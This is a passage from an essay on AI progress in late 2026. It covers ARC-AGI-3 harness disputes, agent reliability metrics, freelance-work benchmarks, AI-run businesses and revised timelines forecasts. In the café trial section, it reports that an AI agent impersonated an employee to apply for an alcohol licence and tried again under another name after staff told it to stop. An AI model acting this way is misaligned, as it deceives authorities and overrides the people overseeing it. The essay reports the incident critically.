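| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The best score on the standard setup was 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Faisal.

The columns differ in the harness. In the standard harness, a model can pass notes to itself from one move to the next, but loses the rest of its reasoning. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, keeps the reasoning and summarises it when it gets too long. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% despite having solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised Sol's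 score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Constantin (2026) took the sceptical view of GPT-6 in an article headed *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. That is true of at most the last 37 points. The model scored the first 62.7 on the standard setup, where the best model in March had scored half a point. The harness contains no information about the games. It lets a model keep its earlier reasoning, as every human tester could.

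Suspicion of a harness is sometimes justified, however. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test them and plan with them. They report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that existing models scored about 99% on the public games with it. People had supplied a good part of the method, much as Ernst and Newell did for GPS. The foundation had seen the danger earlier, when a harness designed around three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

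Chollet rejects a harness made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That rule is sensible, and the 100% score counts under it.

### A closing gap or good preparation

The harness therefore doesn't explain most of the improvement. But developers may have trained their models on thousands of similar games, and their secrecy about training makes this harder to rule out.

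ARC Prize's results give some reason for suspicion. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1. They were also close on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9% and 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, which uses games instead of grid puzzles, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. What Inkling had learned from the puzzles and the rest of its training was almost no use in the games. Sonnet's advantage could come from practice on such games, more general experience of working as an agent, or partly from a better setup.

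ARC-AGI-3 also provides evidence on the other side. Its secret games differ from the public ones, so a model that had learned only the public games would do poorly on them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do in the spring. Even if Astra learned this habit from practice games, working out unknown rules by experiment is a much more general skill than stacking blocks.

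Readers of a July 2026 post, *Current Limitations of LLMs*, argued about the same thing before most of these results came in. One reader thought that laboratories put so much effort into any famous benchmark that it stops measuring general ability, and cited the fact that models did poorly again on each new version of ARC. The post's author replied that models learn the whole category a puzzle belongs to, and that there may be only a few dozen such categories. The author added that it is important in itself if developers can get models to master any chosen skill with a year's attention.

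The delay is also shrinking. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a model reached 85%. ARC-AGI-2 lasted fifteen months at most, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. This could be because models are becoming more general, because developers are getting faster at preparing them, or both.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027, and the first scores should help to separate the two explanations. A model that has become good at unfamiliar problems should do reasonably well on the first day, before anyone has had time to build practice material. If the best models start near zero again and reach 90% by the summer, preparation will look like the better explanation.

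## Reliability in repeated use and in paid work

A model that works out an unfamiliar game once may fail at it the next time. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer and then a wrong one. Most benchmark scores don't show this, because they give only the share of tasks a model got right, often from a single attempt at each.

An employer also needs to know whether a result holds when somebody repeats the task (the fifth question) and whether it holds in work that nobody simplified first (the sixth).

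### At least once, or every time

Researchers measure repeated attempts in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and one attempt doesn't affect the next, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's reliability score is the average, over all its tasks, of a model's chance of succeeding on every repeated attempt at a task. This score depends heavily on how the model's successes are spread across tasks, so three imaginary models that each succeed 70% of the time overall can have very different scores.

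| How the 70% is spread | At least one of four attempts | All four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 99% | 24% |
| Half the tasks always, the other half 40% of the time | 94% | 51% |
| 70% of the tasks always, the rest never | 70% | 70% |

The first model is the best of the three for someone who can easily recognise a right answer. A mathematician with a proof checker can run the model four times and throw away the failures. The third model is better for an office without such a checker, because after a few weeks the staff will know which tasks not to give it.

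Real models' failures are sometimes spread across all tasks and sometimes concentrated in particular ones. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap*, a 2026 essay, collects scores from ten recent benchmarks. On a benchmark of tax work, GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded about 78% of the time and got all five of five attempts right about 29% of the time. A 78% chance of success on every task would give the same result (0.78^5 is about 0.29), so its failures seem to have been spread across tasks, unless the benchmark's makers calculated the second figure from the first. On a test of customer service at a bank, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 37% of the time and got all four of four attempts right about 21% of the time. If it had had a 37% chance of success on every task, it would have got all four right only about 2% of the time, so most of its successes must have come from tasks it could do nearly every time.

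*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports a rule of thumb from METR, the group that measures how long a task models can handle. If a model succeeds in half its attempts across a set of tasks, it will always complete about a third of the tasks, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest. More attempts help only with the middle third.

### Why long jobs are harder

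Many jobs are a long series of steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and nobody corrects its mistakes, its chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with experts and lists reliability among eight barriers to automating most intellectual work, partly because small errors compound in this way.

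People also make mistakes, but they can finish long jobs because they notice and correct most of them. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of steps, and the model or a program monitoring it catches nine out of ten errors and redoes those steps. The rate of uncorrected errors falls to about 0.1% per step, as if the model had made a tenth as many errors, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an uncorrected error rises from 37% to about 90%.

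But a mistake can be corrected only if something detects it and the step can be undone. Mistakes are easier to detect and undo in software than in an order for perishable food, because engineers can run tests and restore an earlier version. This helps to explain how Claude could rewrite Bun so quickly.

Compounding can also make a steady improvement look sudden. If a model's success rate per step rises from 97% to 99.5%, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from about 5% to about 61%. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks something like this happened at the end of 2025. In October most programmers found AI agents too unreliable to use. By December tens of thousands were leaving an agent alone with large projects, though nobody had announced a breakthrough in memory or any other ability that agents were said to lack. The chance of an error at any one step had apparently fallen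 far enough that handing an agent a well-specified job was quicker than doing it yourself.

A similar calculation gives a rough idea of how far reliability lags behind ability. By July 2026 the best models often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person 12 to 24 hours. Take a model that can complete a 16-hour task half the time, and assume that the risk of failure is the same in every hour of work. The longest task it could complete 99% of the time would be

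16 hours × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) = 0.23 hours

or about 14 minutes. To stretch that to 16 hours, the length of task the model can handle would have to double about six times. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, this takes two years. METR's rule of thumb suggests that the risk isn't really spread so evenly, and some of the tasks a model never completes may stay out of reach for longer. Still, a model could easily become dependable at a kind of work a couple of years after it first manages it.

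### Two years of agents

The most careful attempt to track reliability separately from accuracy comes from Princeton. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. They released the first version in February 2026 and later added newer models. They divide reliability into four dimensions:

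- consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result when it does the same task again
- robustness, or whether it copes with reworded instructions, rearranged data and tools that break
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence is a good guide to when it will fail
- safety, or how often it breaks the rules and how much harm that does

The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working through files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to customers and changes bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the remaining 26.

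Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, renamed and reformatted the data, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and asked the agents how confident they were.

Over those two years the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only a little. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer agents broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their real success rate. But they were not much more consistent, and on GAIA some of the newest were worse than older ones at telling their own successes from their failures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well when a tool broke but, oddly, many still had trouble with rephrased requests.

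Part of this result comes from how the study scores consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its score is (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.

Suppose an old model always completes 60% of the tasks and never completes the rest, which gives it a perfect consistency score of 1. A new model also always completes that 60%, and succeeds three times out of four on the rest. It is at least as good on every task and its accuracy is 90%, but its consistency falls to 0.7. Its pass^4 rises from 60% to about 73%, so it is clearly better for an employer who needs four good results in a row.

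The score is useful for telling two equally accurate agents apart, but agents may have become more dependable even if it stayed flat for two years. New abilities are likely to be erratic at first, so a field that keeps adding abilities will keep adding erratic ones.

In response to the related objection that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway, Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model with perfect accuracy would be, but say that no agent is close to that on realistic tasks. They argue that when agents do make mistakes, one that always fails the same tasks is much easier to use safely than one that fails different tasks each time. They are right, and this would matter even if reliability were improving quickly. They also point out that the importance of reliability depends on who checks the work. An agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten can be a good assistant to a programmer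 who reads its output, but a bad replacement for a customer service department.

### Easy questions, sixteen times

GAIA and τ-bench are fairly demanding, so failures on them may come from difficulty as much as from unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions are grouped into 136 families of four, and those within a family differ only in details such as names, order or layout.

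Each of 18 models answered every question six times without tools. If a model gets five of its six answers right, its pass^4 on that question is only 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four of the six answers leave out the wrong one. The main score is even stricter. It is the chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

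| | Right on a single attempt | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had got wrong, so these scores don't mean that Astra gets 2% of all easy questions wrong. People also make mistakes on the exam. Four people tried one question from each family, once rather than sixteen times, with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They got 90.8% right, even after the researchers had removed every question that more than one of the four got wrong.

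The headline score does not show how consistently a model answers each question. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.9% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts, and 97.5% correctly all four times. It missed about a dozen questions every time and got almost all the others right every time. The weaker models were much less consistent. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always missed and half from questions it sometimes missed.

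On these tasks, then, the answer to the fifth question is yes for the best model. Its remaining failures are strangely narrow, since a model that always misses one question usually gets three nearly identical ones right. Asking Astra the same question again almost never helps, but changing the question slightly may.

About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often from misjudging a position or direction or from miscounting. Longer reasoning doesn't help much with these errors. When the researchers reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon could reason, its score for 16 correct answers in a row fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and symbols, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed the changed detail.

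Wording also affects whether models answer text questions correctly. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded benchmark questions in several ways without changing their meaning, and gave them to more than twenty models. A typical model answered between a fifth and a quarter of the school mathematics questions correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others, and did the same for more than half the questions on a test of common misconceptions.

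They also checked whether this was just the usual randomness. When Qwen3-8B answered the same wording of a question on the misconceptions test twice, one answer was right and the other wrong about 7% of the time. With two different wordings, this happened 17% of the time. Testing a model by repeating one prompt therefore makes it look more dependable than it will seem to customers, who phrase things differently. These were small or older models, the newest being a cut-down version of GPT-5.4, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the strongest ones. But the dozen questions that Astra always misses suggest the effect hasn't gone away altogether.

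The improvement between versions is perhaps the most important result in the exam. The chance of at least one mistake in 16 answers fell from 16.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 7.6% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about two months later. It fell from 50.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 26.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. All four models came out after the questions were finished, so how Kelly and colleagues picked the questions can't explain the improvement.

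### Freelance projects

The best-known test that uses real paid work is the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes how it works. The test uses 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. An AI agent is given each project, and human evaluators compare its work with a paid professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The projects include architecture, 3D product design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*.

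| | Share of projects | Number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% | about 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The figures up to July come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (other reports put Fable 5 at 16.1%). Anthropic published the later figures when it released Fable 5.2. The July tests used a stronger harness than the earlier ones, so better software around the model may explain some of the rise up to July, but it would be hard to explain a rise from 6 projects to 99 that way.

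The projects in the index paid $600 on average, and nobody invented them to suit a machine. They are far from toy problems like moving blocks on a table, but they were still tidied to some extent. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar tests and concluded that their tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean a model could take over a whole profession. The index also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. A client might happily pay for some of Fable 5.2's 141 failures after a few corrections, while others may be worthless.

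Models do far better on one of the other tests, OpenAI's GDPval. It covers 44 occupations, including estate agents and financial advisers, with tasks written by people with long experience in each. When OpenAI introduced it in September 2025, the best models beat the human professional about 40% of the time. Wiblin reports that by July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. That month, Fable 5 matched the professional on only 16% of the freelance projects.

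One reason for the gap is that people graded the original GDPval answers while AI models graded the later ones, and a human panel might have been less generous. Still, less than a year earlier the AI graders had preferred the human answers, so the improvement is probably real. Another reason is that many of the freelance projects involve pictures, sound or three-dimensional shapes, and perception is the models' weak point even on easy questions.

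The size of the tasks probably matters most. A GDPval task is one well-specified piece of work. A freelance project has many parts, and a client may reject all of it because of one bad part. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a project has ten parts and a model must get all of them right. A 2.5% success rate on projects then means about 69% on each part, 15.8% means about 83%, and 41.3% means about 92%. A model could therefore nearly solve a test of single parts and still fail most whole projects. The project score could also rise from 16% to 41% in four months without a dramatic improvement on the individual parts.

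### Running a shop

Managing a small business requires deciding what needs to be done, unlike freelance work, which comes with a brief and a deadline. In July 2026, Wiblin reviewed several trials in which AI agents tried to manage a small business.

In Vending-Bench 2, the tidiest of them, a model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can. Models' final balances rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in the year to July. The makers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. The benchmark is an imperfect measure because the best strategy is cutthroat bargaining, which developers have trained some recent models to avoid.

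Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The agent running the café, Mona, hired two baristas and managed them by text message. It arranged the electricity and broadband and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. On most days it ordered the food and coffee on time. But it invented the floor plan in the application, bought 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them, and switched to tinned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones kept going off. It also tried to get an alcohol licence by impersonating an Andon Labs employee. When the staff told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

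In two months the café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The San Francisco shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Its agent, Luna, handled daily operations reasonably well but did hardly any long-term planning.

The losses alone are weak evidence about the agents, because most new cafés run by people also fail, and Andon Labs didn't give an inexperienced human manager an identical café for comparison. The impersonation is more informative, because even a bad manager would rarely do it, let alone do it again after being caught. It also shows why Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average, since a single fraudulent licence application could close a café that can survive a hundred small ordering mistakes.

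The AA-Briefcase benchmark is an attempt to test the same sort of work more systematically. Its projects are meant to resemble a month of product management or industrial strategy, and they involve thousands of disorganised files. Claude Fable 5, the best-performing model, completed everything required in about 3% of the tasks.

Wiblin says the agents' record in business has gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure", which seems about right for the models of early 2026. The same models also failed at least five out of six freelance projects. Fable 5.2 has since more than doubled the best score on those projects, so the trials are already somewhat out of date.

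### A lasting defect or a delay

Arachne Mag makes the fullest argument that unreliability will last. It argues that models are still unreliable at realistic work even though effective computing power for AI has grown about 10,000-fold since 2022. It attributes recent gains mostly to training with automatic checkers, which most office work lacks. Businesses also keep changing, it argues, so developers who train a model on today's procedures may have to retrain it next year, while a clever person can learn a new task in a few days.

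The point about checkers is strong, but the rest is weaker. Most of the essay's evidence is low scores from single attempts at hard tasks, which measure ability as much as reliability. A model that fails a month's worth of product management may not be able to do it yet. The newest model in the essay is Fable 5, and the essay concedes that nobody can confidently predict how reliability will change.

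*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model that compares an AI model's knowledge to a bridge on pylons, with planks that sag in the gaps. If the gaps alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, the average gap is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long gaps, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. This is one reason users find a model less reliable than its benchmark scores suggest.

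Making the model bigger is like doubling the number of pylons, which shrinks the gaps from 2 and 8 metres to 1 and 4. The bridge is as uneven as before, and the walker still spends 80% of the way on the long gaps. But a walker who can manage any gap under 6 metres can safely cross the second bridge and not the first. So models can stay as uneven as ever and still become reliable enough for one kind of work after another.

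In the second half of 2026, mistakes on easy questions roughly halved from one version to the next, and the share of acceptable freelance projects rose from 16% to 41%. These results look more like reliability following ability after a delay than like a permanent defect. There is much less evidence of this for work with no clear brief and no quick feedback. Wiblin points out that no existing test can show whether the gap between tidy and messy work is widening or narrowing, because nobody knows how to measure progress on both with the same scale. A café that turned a profit under an AI manager for a year would be better evidence than another benchmark.

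Whichever reading is right, these failures differ from those of the 1970s. Rabanser and colleagues note that a weak system can be highly reliable within its own limits, and SHRDLU is an example. If it could carry out a command once, it could do so every time in the same scene. It could do nothing outside its simulated tabletop, however often anyone asked. SHRDLU belongs in the bottom row of the table of imaginary models, with a tiny share of tasks at "always" and the rest at "never".

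Winograd could not have made SHRDLU work outside its blocks world by running it more often, adding a checker or buying a faster computer. Somebody would have had to program a new world for it. Mona opened a café without any software written specially for cafés, but did most of the job badly or erratically. People can manage that unreliability to some extent, as they would with a human worker, by checking the orders, signing licence applications themselves and seeing whether a replacement does better. SHRDLU did have one advantage over Mona, because its users could find its limits in ten minutes.

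## How far the comparison should move a forecast

Turning the mixed answers to the six questions into a change of belief takes a little probability theory.

### Breadth as evidence

Start with the chance of human-level AI within ten years, as someone might have judged it before taking account of breadth. Suppose it was 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable today's breadth is if human-level AI is near than if it is far:

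likelihood ratio = P(today's breadth, if near) / P(today's breadth, if far)

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If the odds that human-level AI is near start at 1 to 9, or 10%, the effect of breadth depends on how much more probable it is when human-level AI is near than when it is far. A ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%, and a ratio of 10 would raise them to 10 to 9, or 53%. Unreliability lowers the forecast. If it is half as probable when human-level AI is near as when it is far, its ratio is one half, which reduces odds of 3 to 9 to 1.5 to 9, or 14%.

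Of 1,000 imaginary worlds, 100 are near human-level AI and 900 are far from it. Models as broad as today's exist in 90 of the near worlds and 270 of the far ones, so 90 of the 360 worlds with broad models are near, or 25%. If those models are unreliable in 36 of the 90 near worlds and 216 of the 270 far ones, then 36 of the 252 worlds with broad but unreliable models are near, or about 14%.

The second step uses only worlds that already have broad models. Breadth and unreliability are not independent, since both come from the same way of building models. A model that has just learned to do many new things will probably do some of them erratically at first, however close human-level AI is. Suppose broad models are unreliable in 80% of the near worlds and 80% of the far ones. Then 72 near worlds and 216 far ones remain, so taking unreliability into account leaves the answer at 25%.

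All of these ratios are judgements, because nobody can rerun history and count. An enthusiast might argue that human-level AI could hardly arrive within ten years unless machines could already do many unrelated things, so breadth is about 90% likely if human-level AI is that near. Researchers also tried and failed for decades to build broad machines, so the enthusiast might put breadth at only 9% likely if human-level AI is further off, which gives a ratio of 10. A sceptic might accept the 90% but say that broad models were coming anyway once the web held trillions of words and companies had billions to spend on training data. If breadth is 60% likely even when human-level AI is far off, the ratio is only 1.5.

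| Starting from 10% | Ratio for breadth | Chance after breadth | Ratio for unreliability | Chance after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 1.5 | 14% | 0.5 | 8% |
| In between | 3 | 25% | 0.5 | 14% |
| Enthusiast | 10 | 53% | 1 | 53% |

The starting probability matters as much as the ratios. With a ratio of 3, someone who starts at 1% ends at about 3%, while someone who starts at 30% ends at 56%.

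### Three conclusions that people merge

People can read too much into the argument from breadth because they treat three conclusions as one: that the old failures are a poor guide to today, that human-level AI is near, and that a particular date for its arrival is right.

The old failures show that impressive programs can exist when human-level AI is far away. In 1960 one program could prove theorems and another could play checkers, yet human-level AI was more than sixty years away. This history raises the probability of seeing impressive machines even if human-level AI is far off, so seeing them is weaker evidence that it is near. A forecaster might reasonably cut a forecast from 20% to 10% on these grounds.

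Breadth can justify undoing that cut. If the early programs failed because somebody had to prepare each domain by hand, and today's models mostly don't need that, the early failures are weaker evidence about what today's models will do. The forecaster can go back to 20%. Going higher requires a further argument. A forecaster who uses breadth to remove the cut and then multiplies by 3 because of breadth may be counting the same evidence twice.

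To conclude that human-level AI is near, a forecaster also needs to estimate how much work remains. Someone could agree that the methods extend to nearly every field and still think that long-term memory, or reliable work without clear instructions, will take thirty years. Giving a date also requires an estimate of how fast that work will go. I. J. Good's forecasts slipped by more than a decade, though he remained just as confident that an ultraintelligent machine was coming.

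### A recent record of expecting too little

More recent forecasts also have a track record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with what happened over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only a little. Todd thinks that anyone who expected what the leaders promised in six months to take six to eighteen would have been fairly accurate.

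Todd also underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025, Todd expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, came in November 2026.

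These misses give some support to a breadth ratio above 1.5. If today's models were what one should expect when human-level AI is far away, the people who thought it was far away should have predicted them, and on the whole they didn't. But the survey question was about mathematics, where answers are unusually easy to check, so it is better evidence about depth in one field than about breadth.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made a more varied set of predictions. In January 2026 she published ten tasks on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, in pairs covering games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. She gave AI about an 80% chance of completing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of completing the harder one. She scored her predictions in August, with help from two models, in a second post for Planned Obsolescence (2026).

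| | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: nowhere near |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality short film: not yet, but possible by December |
| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make a very good ten-hour text adventure: not yet |
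| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done in spirit |

Overall, Cotra thought the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. She did not think this meant she had to raise her probabilities for more extreme events. She also noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

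The most interesting failure is organising a wedding. A machine that could do it would make somebody money, and every part of the job is ordinary, but it means dealing with caterers and photographers for months and keeping track of what everyone agreed. AI still could not be left to seat a hundred guests on its own in the year that it helped to solve a Millennium Prize problem.

Forecasters have sometimes expected faster progress than occurred. Cotra's predictions for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark, though much too low on revenue. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July Lifland and Kokotajlo had revised that to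 about 75%. Their scenario was too fast, but anyone who dismissed it as science fiction was much further off.

Most of these scores are also for benchmarks, revenue and well-defined tasks. Most forecasters expected no large economy-wide effect on output or employment by now, and Todd notes that they were right.

### What forecasters expect now

The forecasts changed abruptly in November 2026, after METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining internal performance data, staffing, computing power and surveys, and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current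 speed-up.

That finding is remarkable but very uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

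Five days later the AI Futures Project published new dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development down by much. This means AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the AI researcher soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

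Their reasoning is a good example of using likelihoods. The group's model simulates many possible futures. METR's figures now implied that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given this a chance of under 4%. So the group kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure and checked when the AI researcher arrived in them. The median was February 2027. The dates moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

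This is a sensible way to learn from a surprise, but it relies on the small minority of simulations that happened to fit, and the model's makers say it went wrong and aren't sure why. They also tried simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in research skill gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. The methods all start from much the same evidence, mostly from one company, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent sources would be.

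The group's dates have also moved several times this year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 over the previous three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed. The dates moved again in November. Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but a date that can move by more than a year in three months should have wide error bars.

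Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the AI researcher is a little less than 50% likely to arrive in 2027 and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. He also complains that most of them should have moved months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing this pace. He is right as a matter of probability, because the more a forecaster had already believed the companies, the less METR's report should have changed the forecast.

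| | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | Just under 50% in 2027 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | AI that can do nearly all AI research at the leading company | 10% by the end of 2026 |
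| Cotra, January 2026 | AI better than the leading expert in every field | 5% by the end of 2026 |

Two of these forecasts, Lifland and colleagues' and Cotra's, are about AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, while the other three are only about AI research. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to waiting for human-level AI at all. They argued that AI's effects don't change suddenly at any threshold of ability, so a company's announcement that it has reached AGI is no reason to act differently. In their view, the effects depend on how quickly businesses and governments reorganise their work around AI, which usually takes decades.

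AI's small effect on the economy so far fits their view. But their argument is strongest for the spread of AI through hospitals, banks and ministries. An AI company that automates its own research doesn't have to wait for others to adopt the technology, so the speed of adoption elsewhere doesn't rule out the November forecasts.

The case for longer timelines has weakened in one respect since the summer. In July Wiblin thought the jump with Claude Mythos, an unusually large model released that spring, might have been a one-off effect of its size, because progress over the next two months had returned to its earlier rate. METR's team, with data up to October, was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the speed-up.

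Wiblin's other cautions are still good. METR's older estimates of how long a task AI can handle compare models with skilled people who have never seen the program they are working on. An employee who knew the program well might need only a tenth of the time. If that were true of every task, the models would be 3.3 doublings behind where they seem to be, or about thirteen months at one doubling every four months. That delay would undermine a forecast for 2027, but not one for the early 2030s. The more serious objection is that the training that worked for code may not work for messy jobs with slow feedback. If so, the length of coding tasks AI can handle doesn't indicate when it will be able to do those jobs, and human-level AI could be decades away even if AI does superb mathematics next year.

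### Whether AI research is enough

Breadth plays a surprisingly small part in the November forecasts. Their main evidence is a measured speed-up in one field, AI research. The idea is that a model can be very bad at other tasks, such as those involving weddings and cafés, provided it can do the research that produces better models. Those models would then be able to do the tasks it could not.

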